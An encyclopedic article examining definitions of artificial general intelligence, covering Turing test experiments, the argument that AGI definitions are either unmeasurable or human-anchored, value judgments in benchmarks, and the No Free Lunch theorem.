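# Definitions of AGI: whether they can be measured, and how far they depend on human ability

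## What AGI has been taken to mean, and what measuring it requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence system with broad rather than single-purpose ability. On most accounts, an AGI could play chess, learn a trade, hold a conversation and work through a proof, whereas a chess program can only play chess. People disagree about how broad the ability must be and what it should be compared with. The dispute matters in practice because companies say they are building AGI and researchers argue over how near it is. Critics, including Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv in a February 2026 paper, argue that every common definition either cannot be turned into a measurement or describes as "general" what is only typical of human beings.

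### The term and its meanings

Mark Gubrud first used the term "AGI" in a 1997 paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could take over any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) quotes his examples, which include organizing a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. Gubrud cared whether a system could replace human brains in such jobs, and did not require it to be conscious or designed like a brain.

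In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined the same term without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel as the title of a book, which came out in 2007. The book uses the term for systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems and "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were built. Gubrud measured a machine against human brains and human work, but the definition in Goertzel's book does not mention humans.

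Many more definitions have appeared since. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list nineteen accounts of AGI and related ideas, including two from critics of the whole concept, and warn that the shared term gives a false impression of agreement. Most of the influential definitions fall into five families, which differ in what counts as achieving AGI.

The oldest definition comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. In 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter measured success at reaching goals in any environment. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson used paid work as the standard in 2005, as did OpenAI in its 2018 Charter. Others take the range of human mental abilities as the target. They include Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind; Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at the same company, who proposed "levels" of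 AGI in 2023; and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, writing in 2025. François Chollet, who designs tests of abstract reasoning, defines AGI by the ability to learn new skills. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote the definitions by Nilsson, OpenAI, Morris and Chollet.

| What counts as the achievement | Proponent | Definition, quoted or paraphrased | Comparison named in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing as human | Turing (1950) | An interrogator conversing by text cannot reliably tell the machine from a person | A human witness |
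| Reaching goals in any environment | Legg and Hutter (2007) | Success at reaching goals across a wide range of environments | None |
| Doing paid work | Nilsson (2005) | "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated" | Jobs that people hold |
| Doing paid work | OpenAI Charter (2018) | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | "Humans", not further specified |
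| Matching human mental abilities | Hassabis | A system with all the mental abilities that people have | People in general |
| Matching human mental abilities | Morris and colleagues (2023) | Generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" | Human-level performance on each task |
| Matching human mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | A system with the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult | A well-educated adult |
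| Learning new skills | Chollet (2019) | "capable of efficiently acquiring new skills and solving novel problems" | None |

### From a definition to a measurement

An operational definition states how to test whether something meets it. For example, "a fever is a body temperature above 38 °C" becomes operational once it specifies which thermometer to use and where to put it. Of the entries in the table, only Turing's is close to operational as it stands. The others require six more decisions before anyone can test a system against them.

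The tester first has to choose the tasks. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide the human mind into ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and want several tasks for each. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks in 2022, one of which requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make a cup of coffee. Including physical tasks like this can guarantee that a system without a body fails.

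No one can run every task in an open-ended domain, so testers draw a sample and give each task a weight. The set of tasks together with their weights is the task distribution. If a system scores $s_i$ on task type $i$, and that type has weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, its overall score is

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i.$$

The weights given to different tasks can determine which system scores higher. If system A scores 90 on written tasks and 10 on physical ones, and system B scores 50 on both, they tie at 50 when the weights are equal. A leads by 70 to 50 if written tasks get three quarters of the weight, but trails by 30 to 50 if physical tasks do. Phrases such as "most economically valuable work" don't specify the weights, since "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages.

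Each task also needs a scoring scale, such as the share of correct answers or the time taken. Burnell and colleagues propose the percentage of people in a human sample whom the system outperforms. That scale is easy to read, but a system slightly better than the best person in the sample gets the same score as one that is vastly better.

A percentile also requires a group of people to compare with, and that group's measured performance on the same tasks is called the human baseline. Burnell and colleagues propose recruiting a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions and tools as the machine. Other definitions use different comparisons. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers set human-level AI at the level of an average human. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in their 2023 book *The Coming Wave*,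 ask for a machine "better than the smartest humans" at every mental skill.

The separate scores need a combining rule, a formula that turns them into one score or verdict. The weighted sum above lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean allows less of this, so system A's 90 and 10 combine to 30, while system B's two 50s combine to 50. Taking the minimum gives A 10 and B 50. The choice of rule matters a great deal for AI systems because they tend to have jagged profiles, far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. Burnell and colleagues plot a profile across the ten faculties instead of calculating a single total.

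The last requirement is a pass mark, the score at which a system counts as AGI. Marcus required a system to pass three of his five tasks. Burnell and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems, one above the human median on all ten faculties and one at the 99th percentile on all ten, but don't say which of them would be AGI. Some researchers think a pass mark isn't worth setting. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that general intelligence calls for "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition."

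A tester can make all six choices precisely and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. An English vocabulary quiz given to someone who reads only Korean yields an exact score but doesn't measure that person's vocabulary. In AI, the usual threats to construct validity are test items that a model has already met in its training data and tasks that a system can solve without the ability being tested. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to the long argument over whether benchmarks of "language understanding" measure understanding, and trace much of the problem to concepts that researchers never specified well enough to check.

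### The Turing test as a measurement

The Turing test is a good first case because it has been run many times and because it involves people at every point. Turing began with a parlour game in which a man, answering in writing, tries to convince an interrogator that he is a woman, while a woman competes with him. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. As *Who are you?* (2026) explains, the criterion was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man. In the version that became standard, the interrogator has to say which of two hidden "witnesses" is the person and which is the machine.

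A measurement is human-anchored when its choice of tasks, scoring scale or pass mark depends on human ability. The Turing test is human-anchored in all three. A human interrogator chooses the questions, decides how much each answer counts and gives the verdict that serves as the score. To pass, the machine must do as well as another human.

People have read the Turing test's pass mark in several ways. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* treats this as a forecast rather than the criterion, but *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) notes that later writers often use about 67 to 70% as the threshold. A stricter reading requires interrogators to do no better than chance.

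Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, applied the strict reading in a study circulated in 2025. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer replication. In the main experiments, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid participants from the online platform Prolific played 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The programs were large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to continue it) and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

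Some models received a minimal instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some background on the game and recent news. Others also received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human, so at 50% the program was picked as often as the real person.

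| Program | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |

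Across both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. In this design, a model passes if the data fail to show that interrogators beat chance, a result that careless interrogators would also produce. ELIZA was included to check for this, and interrogators spotted it at a rate well above chance, so they were not merely guessing. GPT-4.5 also met a stricter standard, because interrogators in both groups picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person.

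Whether a model passes depends heavily on the pass mark. Under the 70% reading, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would pass even without a persona, because interrogators across both groups correctly identified the human only 64% and 62% of the time, respectively. Against ELIZA, a sixty-year-old rule-based chatbot, the Prolific participants were right 73% of the time, so it missed the mark by three points. An earlier study by Jones and Bergen, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, shows the same sensitivity. Participants, who each talked to only one partner, judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, which is above chance but below the 67% for actual people.

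### Replications and a dispute over design

Five minutes may be too short for the chat, so Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more Prolific participants, who played 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Again, both language models passed, though GPT-5 did so by a smaller margin than GPT-4.5 had.

Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen expected a model to do worse in Finnish, a language with far less training text and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms, but it passed there as well. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2, without a time limit, in which 17 final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. They counted this as a pass because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, but with so few games that test can easily miss a real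 difference. The figures are compatible with judges who are right about two times in three. The judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and when they relied on such language cues, they made more wrong identifications than right ones.

Rahimov and colleagues think that the usual designs are too easy. They object that in the 2025 version of Jones and Bergen's study, participants switched between the roles of interrogator and witness, nobody checked whether they had understood the instructions, and correct verdicts earned no bonus. In their own "enhanced" test, the interrogator and the human witness work together to expose the machine, and both earn a bonus if they succeed. Rahimov and colleagues report that an off-the-shelf language model passed a simple two-minute version but failed the enhanced one. They also cite a study without a time limit in which interrogators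 identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. That model is older than GPT-4.5, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the design and how much from the model. The 15-minute replication addresses the complaint about time but not the one about incentives, and Jones and Bergen themselves list paid incentives and expert interrogators as things still to try.

Even in a perfectly designed test, people may fail to tell two sources apart either because the sources do not differ or because the judges miss the difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these cases by showing judges pairs of written answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, one answer by a person and one by a GPT model. On a sensitivity scale where 0 is guessing, human judges scored 0.77 when asked to pick out GPT-5's answer and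 0.27 when asked to pick out the person's. GPT-5, as a judge, scored above 2 on both. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors sorted the answers correctly about 92% of the time. These were paired texts and not live conversations, so the result does not overturn the passes above, but it does show that a failure to tell the two apart can reflect the judge's limits as much as the machine's ability.

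### Why passing did not settle the matter

In Jones and Bergen's data, Turing test scores do not rise and fall with general ability. GPT-4o without a persona won 21% of its games and ELIZA won 23%, although GPT-4o can write working software and ELIZA can do little more than turn a user's sentences back into questions. Adding a persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without changing the underlying model. The test is therefore operational, but its construct validity as a test of intelligence is poor.

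The interrogators' behaviour explains much of this. Turing imagined questions about chess and arithmetic, but in Jones and Bergen's games 61% of interrogators' sessions included small talk and only 12% probed knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators were most often right when they judged a witness human because it did not know something. To pass, a capable machine therefore has to hide part of what it can do. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that some human behaviour is unintelligent and that some intelligent behaviour, such as fast and faultless arithmetic, is inhuman. It adds that the program that won the first Loebner Prize (a yearly Turing-test contest) in 1991 misled its judges partly by faking typing errors.

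Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly one of "humanlikeness". Segersven and Henttonen go further and treat it as a test of whether someone can pass as a member of a particular social world.

The Turing test still has defenders. Jones and Bergen observe that simple tricks alone cannot win a three-party game, since the machine must seem more human than a real person who is trying just as hard. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine would give strong evidence of human-level intelligence, at least in the virtual world, if expert judges could not tell it from a human through long, varied exchanges that included real work such as building websites. That is plausible, though most of the evidence would come from the work and little from the machine's passing as human.

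AI researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) about an article in *Science*. The article argues that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of AGI.

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes a version of the test that doesn't require human participants, since any agent can be the judge, the imitator or the target of imitation. Games played among AI models ranked them much as standard benchmarks do. Without people, though, the score measures how well one program imitates another, and someone still has to decide which program is worth imitating.

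## The argument that every definition is either unmeasurable or tied to humans

The Turing test, which is built on imitation, rewards resemblance to people. In their February 2026 paper, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv find that most definitions of AGI also rely on humans. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, people mistake their own intelligence for general intelligence because they cannot see their own blind spots.

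### How the paper judges definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions along two axes. One is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. A system that knows no Finnish today but could learn it in a week fails a definition about doing and passes one about learning. The other axis is the scope of the tasks, which has four grades. The distinctions that matter most for the argument are between every possible task and the tasks humans can do, and between tasks of any kind and important ones.

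They then ask whether a definition is feasible (some system could meet it), consistent (what it describes can fairly be called "general") and assessable (someone could find out whether a system meets it). In their view, no current definition of AGI meets all three criteria.

No system could feasibly meet a definition that covers every possible task. Much of what people mean by "do anything" is planning and deciding under uncertainty, and even simplified planning problems can require more computation than any computer could finish. A system built for a narrower range of situations can exploit their regularities and avoid the worst cases. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning method beats another when performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems.

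They object that defining AGI as whatever humans can do is inconsistent. In their view, human abilities are specialisms shaped by evolution and environment, so a machine that matched them all would be no more general than a person. Definitions that list skills are a problem for a different reason: the number of possible skills is unlimited, so testing them one at a time would never end. They come closest to accepting Chollet's definition, because it concerns learning, but they object to his calling it "general" and to his using human intelligence as the benchmark. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they measure by speed of learning.

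*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) agrees that surprisingly few of the many definitions of AGI have operational content, but it draws the milder conclusion that pursuing AGI directly is premature, whichever definition one prefers.

The paper by Goldfeder and colleagues contains an error that affects how far its verdicts can be trusted. Its table of definitions lists OpenAI's wording about "economically valuable work" twice, once under OpenAI and once under Morris and colleagues, and gives a different failure each time. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) quote that wording in *Position*, their paper on levels of AGI, as one of nine case studies, and criticise it for leaving out abilities without a clear economic value. The table therefore puts OpenAI's definition where readers would expect the one that Morris and colleagues defend. The two entries don't necessarily contradict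 each other, since one definition can fail two requirements, but they suggest that the requirements are loose enough for the same words to receive different verdicts.

### The argument as a dilemma

The numbered steps below reconstruct an argument by Goldfeder and colleagues. The form and wording are not theirs.

1. A definition of AGI covers either all tasks or a selection of them.
2. No system could be good at all tasks, and no one could measure whether it was.
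3. The selections in use all refer to human ability.
4. Human ability is not general.
5. So no current definition is both measurable and about generality.

The conclusion covers only current definitions, because the claim about selections describes what people have proposed so far. One good selection that doesn't refer to human ability would disprove it. The claim that human ability is not general needs separate evidence, since "general" could mean "able to do everything" or just "broad".

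In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) poses a similar dilemma that doesn't depend on human ability. Suppose an AGI must be able to solve any problem. If "any" has no limits, it includes problems that no program can solve, such as the halting problem, which is to decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. If the problems are restricted to a solvable class, "universal problem solver" just means "competent within this class".

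Majumdar therefore treats AGI as relative to a family of tasks, the weights on those tasks, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing power, memory, time and tools. Without these, he says, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined rather than false. To prove that the weights matter, he considers a system that does one task well and another badly. The system can pass if all the weight is on the first task, but it fails if all the weight is on the second.

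One might try to avoid choosing weights by requiring a good score under every possible weighting. Majumdar shows what this does to a finite list of tasks. If $s_j$ is the score on task $j$ and $\mu_j$ its weight, then the lowest score over all weightings is

$$\min_{\mu} \sum_j \mu_j s_j = \min_j s_j.$$

The guaranteed score is the score on the worst task, as if the combining rule took the minimum. Adding one absurd task to the list could reduce that score to zero.

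Majumdar goes too far when he says that arbitrarily small changes in the task weights can make a system stop counting as an AGI. His theorem allows a system to fail on a certain share of tasks, so arbitrarily small changes are enough only if the system is already at that limit. If the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and the system fails on 4%, more than 6% of the total weight must move onto tasks it fails before it stops qualifying.

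His own definition also has an odd consequence. One of its nine conditions is that access to tools must improve the system's average score by a fixed amount, so a system that already scored perfectly without tools would not count as an AGI.

### Three senses of "unmeasurable"

The charge that nobody can measure AGI covers three separate problems, and each has a different remedy.

Some quantities are uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate them exactly, however long it runs. Majumdar uses reasoning in the style of Rice's theorem to argue that whether a system is an AGI is similarly undecidable. Under that theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial pattern of behaviour. This also rules out a perfect checker for whether a program sorts every list correctly, yet programmers routinely test sorting programs.

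The theorem rules out a procedure that is always right about every system, but it still allows an estimate for one system. If a system succeeds on 360 of 400 tasks drawn at random from an agreed distribution, its success rate on that distribution is about 90%, give or take three points. Uncomputability is a more serious obstacle when it affects the scores or the weights, as it does in Legg and Hutter's measure.

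Morris and colleagues say it is impossible to list everything a sufficiently general intelligence could do, so they propose a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. They accept that a system might still fail some task nobody has tried, but expect such failures eventually to become too specialised to matter in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise concede in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that their examples are not exhaustive and that their tests of general knowledge cover only some subjects.

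A definition that covers infinitely many tasks can still be measurable. Suppose the first task has a weight of one half, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. The first ten tasks then carry 99.9% of the weight, so testing them fixes a score out of 100 to within a tenth of a point. This weighting answers the objection that such a definition is unmeasurable, but it makes the score depend almost entirely on which tasks come first. Random sampling has the same limitation, because it needs a list to draw from. A tester can estimate someone's vocabulary by drawing words from a dictionary, but no one has an equivalent list of tasks.

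Even with every score in hand, people may disagree about whether the scores amount to AGI, because there is no agreed rule for deciding, and more test results would not settle the disagreement. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides of the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. The paper likens intelligence to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, which carries praise, has many parts, and remains disputed among people who know it is disputed.

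Morris and colleagues deliberately leave open what share of a benchmark a system must pass to reach a given level. They predict only that it will be very high but probably below 100%. They also don't settle whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. A committee could simply decide both points, and the result would be measurable, though others might not accept its decision.

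This last problem affects narrow definitions as much as broad ones. Marcus's list has only five tasks, so anyone can run the whole test, but his critics can still deny that passing three of them makes a system an AGI. Choosing a set of tasks therefore doesn't guarantee an uncontested measurement, although the dilemma might suggest that it does.

### Where human ability enters

The Turing test is tied to humans in its choice of tasks, its scoring scale and its pass mark. The other definitions introduced so far differ in which of these three depend on human ability.

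| Definition | Choice of tasks | Scoring scale | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Whatever a human interrogator asks | The interrogator's judgment | As convincing as a real person |
| OpenAI Charter | Work with economic value | Not stated | Better than "humans" at most of it |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Non-physical tasks that people value | Percentile among adults with the relevant skill | 50th percentile on most tasks |
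| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties of the human mind | Percentage of a human sample outperformed | None set |
| Marcus | Five tasks that people do | Done or not done | Three out of five |

Of these three uses of human ability, only the choice of tasks directly limits breadth. If the tasks come solely from what people can do, a perfect score doesn't show whether a system can do anything else. Using human ability as a unit of measurement doesn't impose this limit. Engineers once compared steam engines with horses, and "horsepower" is still a unit of power, but that doesn't imply engines can only do what horses do. A pass mark need not limit breadth either, since "at least as good as a typical adult" sets how well a system must perform but not how many kinds of task it must perform well at.

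The scale can restrict the tasks indirectly, though. Percentiles distinguish between systems only on tasks where people's scores vary. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system might communicate with animals or decode thoughts from brain signals. If every human scores zero on such a task, any success puts a machine at the top of the scale. A tester who wants informative percentiles will therefore tend to choose tasks that humans can do.

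There is fairly strong evidence that current selections refer to humans. Burnell and colleagues state that their framework captures the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare the wording used by three companies. Microsoft defines AGI as AI that matches human performance at all tasks, and Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's Charter also compares AI with humans, but none of the three definitions specifies whether the human is the best at each task, an average person or someone picked at random.

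### Is "general" a harmless name?

A defender of these definitions could accept all of this and still see no problem. Doctors are called general practitioners even though they don't perform brain surgery. If "general" means "about as broad as a person", the narrowness of human ability is no objection to calling human-level AI "general". Hassabis made much the same point on X in December 2025, writing that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

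Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the name matters because treating human breadth as the goal leads researchers to test machines mainly on what people do and to spend resources on a generalist that specialists will beat. They see no reason why the most capable machines should have the same spread of abilities as humans. Their main example of what specialisation can achieve is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

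That answer changes the question from whether the definition is coherent to whether it is good for research, which depends on evidence. AlphaFold is an awkward example for this argument because its maker, DeepMind, had AGI as its official long-term aim, as Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) note in *Unsocial Intelligence*. Aiming at AGI evidently did not stop the company from building a specialized system, although one case is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

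If the naming convention is accepted, the dilemma supports only a weaker conclusion. Definitions based on human tasks would no longer contradict themselves, but they would measure human-like breadth under a name that suggests something broader. Anyone using one would still have to specify which humans and which tasks, and could not treat a high score as evidence of ability on tasks outside the human range.

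### Could a selection rest on something other than human ability?

Some recent proposals don't use human scores. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sorts AI systems into five levels, from fixed automation to "Full AGI". To count as "self-improving", a system must keep improving for at least seven days in a row in at least one area. For the next level, "Baby AGI", it must improve in several areas faster than a threshold that the testers publish in advance. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar scale, and its criterion for AGI is sustained self-improvement across varied tests. It judges a system in each area by its worst result there.

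On these scales, neither the scores nor the pass mark depends on how well people do. This makes them counterexamples, though fairly weak ones, to a strict reading of the claim that all current selections refer to humans. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* lists reasoning, learning, memory, tool use and social interaction as possible areas, and these could all be topics in a human psychology textbook. The numerical thresholds in the Kardashev-style scale are defaults that each field may tighten, so people could still disagree about whether a system passes. The top level also requires self-improvement, which is different from breadth, so a system that could already do almost everything but had stopped improving would not reach it.

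Another option is to list tasks that people need done. Such a list would reflect human interests without being limited by human ability. For example, AlphaFold works out protein structures better than any biologist can, and people badly want the results. Goldfeder and colleagues take this approach in their own proposal, which includes tasks beyond human reach as long as they have "utility". They admit that they have not defined utility precisely, and mention economic value and social agreement as candidates. Applying their proposal therefore requires someone to decide what is useful and to whom.

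### Value judgments presented as technical ones

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) argue that every definition of AGI rests on assumptions about what is worth doing or building, and that many definitions present those assumptions as technical matters. They describe intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone "generous" describes what they do with their money and also expresses approval of it. Calling behaviour intelligent does both too, so anyone who designs a test of intelligence has to decide which behaviour deserves approval.

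For example, Morris and colleagues do not require an AGI to have physical skills. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this choice unexplained, since physical tasks are no harder to test than mental ones. That is a little unfair, because Morris and colleagues note that most definitions focus on non-physical tasks and that robotics lags behind. But neither observation shows that a cook's skill matters less to general intelligence than a translator's, and the second comes close to dropping a requirement because machines do badly at it.

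In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they acknowledged that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Their claim implies a similar ranking, in which these abilities are less important than translating or writing code. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, the two gave no reason for this ranking.

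This criticism is broader than the dilemma because it also applies to measures that leave humans out. In their 2025 paper on AGI as a research goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give universal intelligence as an example of a definition that is presumed to be neutral. This measure, proposed by Legg and Hutter, rewards success at reaching goals, whatever the goals are, so a machine that turned the world into paperclips very efficiently could score very well. One could instead hold that intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing, and choosing between these views is not a technical matter.

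Calling a system "general" also leaves open which kind of generality is meant. The 2025 paper lists eight meanings of the word in machine learning, including variety of tasks, goals, or data, and success on material absent from training. A system can be general in one of these ways and narrow in another. The paper uses the term "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what the tool is for.

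According to the 2024 paper, even wanting a common measure reflects a preference. Shared numbers help large institutions coordinate and automate their decisions, while less powerful groups often resist by insisting some things cannot be measured. Once organisations build a measure into their work, as universities have with rankings, they come to take it for granted and adapt to it. Morris and colleagues want to use one set of levels to compare models, assess risks and track progress, but the best standard for one purpose may not suit the others.

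None of this makes AGI unmeasurable. Governments measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods, and they have to judge whose spending matters when they choose the basket. The index is still useful because statisticians publish the basket and its weights, so critics can argue for different ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would probably accept the comparison, since they say that value-laden choices are not a flaw in themselves and object mainly to leaving them unstated. By that standard, Morris and colleagues do better than most, because they say openly that an AGI benchmark should consist of tasks people value, and not only for economic reasons. They also ask for many perspectives on which tasks to include.

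Setting the pass mark involves the same kind of judgment. A government that wants to impose safety rules on any system that reaches AGI should set a low threshold, because missing a dangerous system would be worse than regulating a harmless one. A hospital that wants to know whether a system can work without supervision should set a high one, because its greater worry is passing a system that isn't good enough. The two could rightly reach different verdicts from the same scores on the same tasks.

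## Whether any mind, human or artificial, is general

The argument against current definitions of AGI relies on the premise that human ability is not general. Its supporters defend this premise with a mathematical theorem about all learners and with examples of things people do badly or cannot do.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known form of the No Free Lunch theorem in 1997, for methods that search for the best solution to a problem. The version for learning is easier to follow. Suppose there is a finite set $X$ of inputs and a finite set $Y$ of possible answers, and an unknown rule $f$ gives each input one answer. A learner $L$ sees the right answers for some of the inputs and predicts the rest. Let $\mathrm{acc}(L,f)$ be the share of those predictions that are correct. There are $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible rules, and if each of them counts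 equally, then for every learner

$$\frac{1}{|Y|^{|X|}}\sum_{f}\mathrm{acc}(L,f)=\frac{1}{|Y|}.$$

With yes/no answers, the right-hand side is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Only unseen inputs count, because any learner could memorise the others.

A forager might encounter three kinds of mushroom, red, brown and white. Each kind is either edible or poisonous, so there are eight possible combinations. The forager learns whether red and brown are edible and has to predict whether white is. The forager could assume either that white is like red or that it differs from red.

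| Red | Brown | White | "White is like red" | "White is unlike red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edible | edible | edible | right | wrong |
| edible | edible | poisonous | wrong | right |
| edible | poisonous | edible | right | wrong |
| edible | poisonous | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | edible | edible | wrong | right |
| poisonous | edible | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | poisonous | edible | wrong | right |
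| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

Each strategy is right under four of the eight rules, so each averages 50%. Knowing whether red and brown are edible doesn't help. If red is edible and brown is poisonous, for example, only two rules fit, and they give opposite answers for white.

A learner can therefore beat guessing only by assuming something about the problems it will meet. The theorem gives every rule the same weight, so it doesn't show that all learners do equally well in practice. If red and white mushrooms match in 80% of the places where people forage, the first strategy is right 80% of the time and the second only 20%.

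Weighting all rules equally amounts to assuming that the world is noise. Writing out a rule about 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 yes/no answers, or bits. There are $2^{1000}$ such rules but fewer than $2^{990}$ descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one rule in a thousand can be described in a way that saves more than ten bits. Nearly all the rules in the average are therefore patternless lists that a learner could only memorize. The rules people care about, such as which emails are spam, have far more structure. AISafety.info, an introductory site on the risks of AI, concludes that the theorem is no obstacle to AGI, since an AGI has to do well in only one universe.

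*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the No Free Lunch theorem against definitions that cover every computable task. It then restates the theorem in terms of energy, arguing that a system that spreads a finite supply over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each one, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it. This is a different argument, because the theorem holds even for learners with unlimited energy. The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one task does little for the others, but a child who learns to read can then use books to learn law, cooking and chess. The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, because that measure gives simpler environments more weight.

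The theorem therefore supports the premise only if "general" means "better than guessing when every conceivable problem counts equally". Nothing is general in that sense, and nobody who calls people general means that. Whether people can solve a wide range of problems that have some structure depends on facts about people, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### The case that people are specialists

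Goldfeder and colleagues reject two common claims about how general humans are. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do a great variety of things, from planning a journey to picturing an object from another angle. The second is that people can train for any task, including medicine, plumbing and chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, as evidence against the claim about ordinary adults. Walking is easy for people but hard for computers, while chess is hard for people but turned out to be much easier for computers. They explain this by evolution. Human ancestors needed to move around and understand what they saw, so natural selection refined those skills until they felt effortless, but survival never depended on chess. They argue that people then mistake these evolved skills for a general ability.

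They use Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, to argue against the claim that people can train for anything. He is excellent by human standards, but a programmer can fairly easily write a program that plays far better. LeCun attributes this gap to human memory, because a player who chooses a move by search has to follow a branching tree of continuations, and people can keep very few branches in mind. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking two moves ahead for each side means considering $30^4$, or 810,000, sequences.

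The chess example shows less than Goldfeder and colleagues intend, because Carlsen's inferiority to a computer concerns how well people can do something, while generality concerns how many kinds of things they can do. Someone who has never seen a chessboard can learn the rules in an afternoon and learn to drive the following month, but a chess engine can only play chess. A generalist should expect to lose to a specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves cite the ecological finding that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. That is a reason to build specialised machines, but not to deny that generalists exist. Ecologists call species generalists without requiring them to thrive everywhere.

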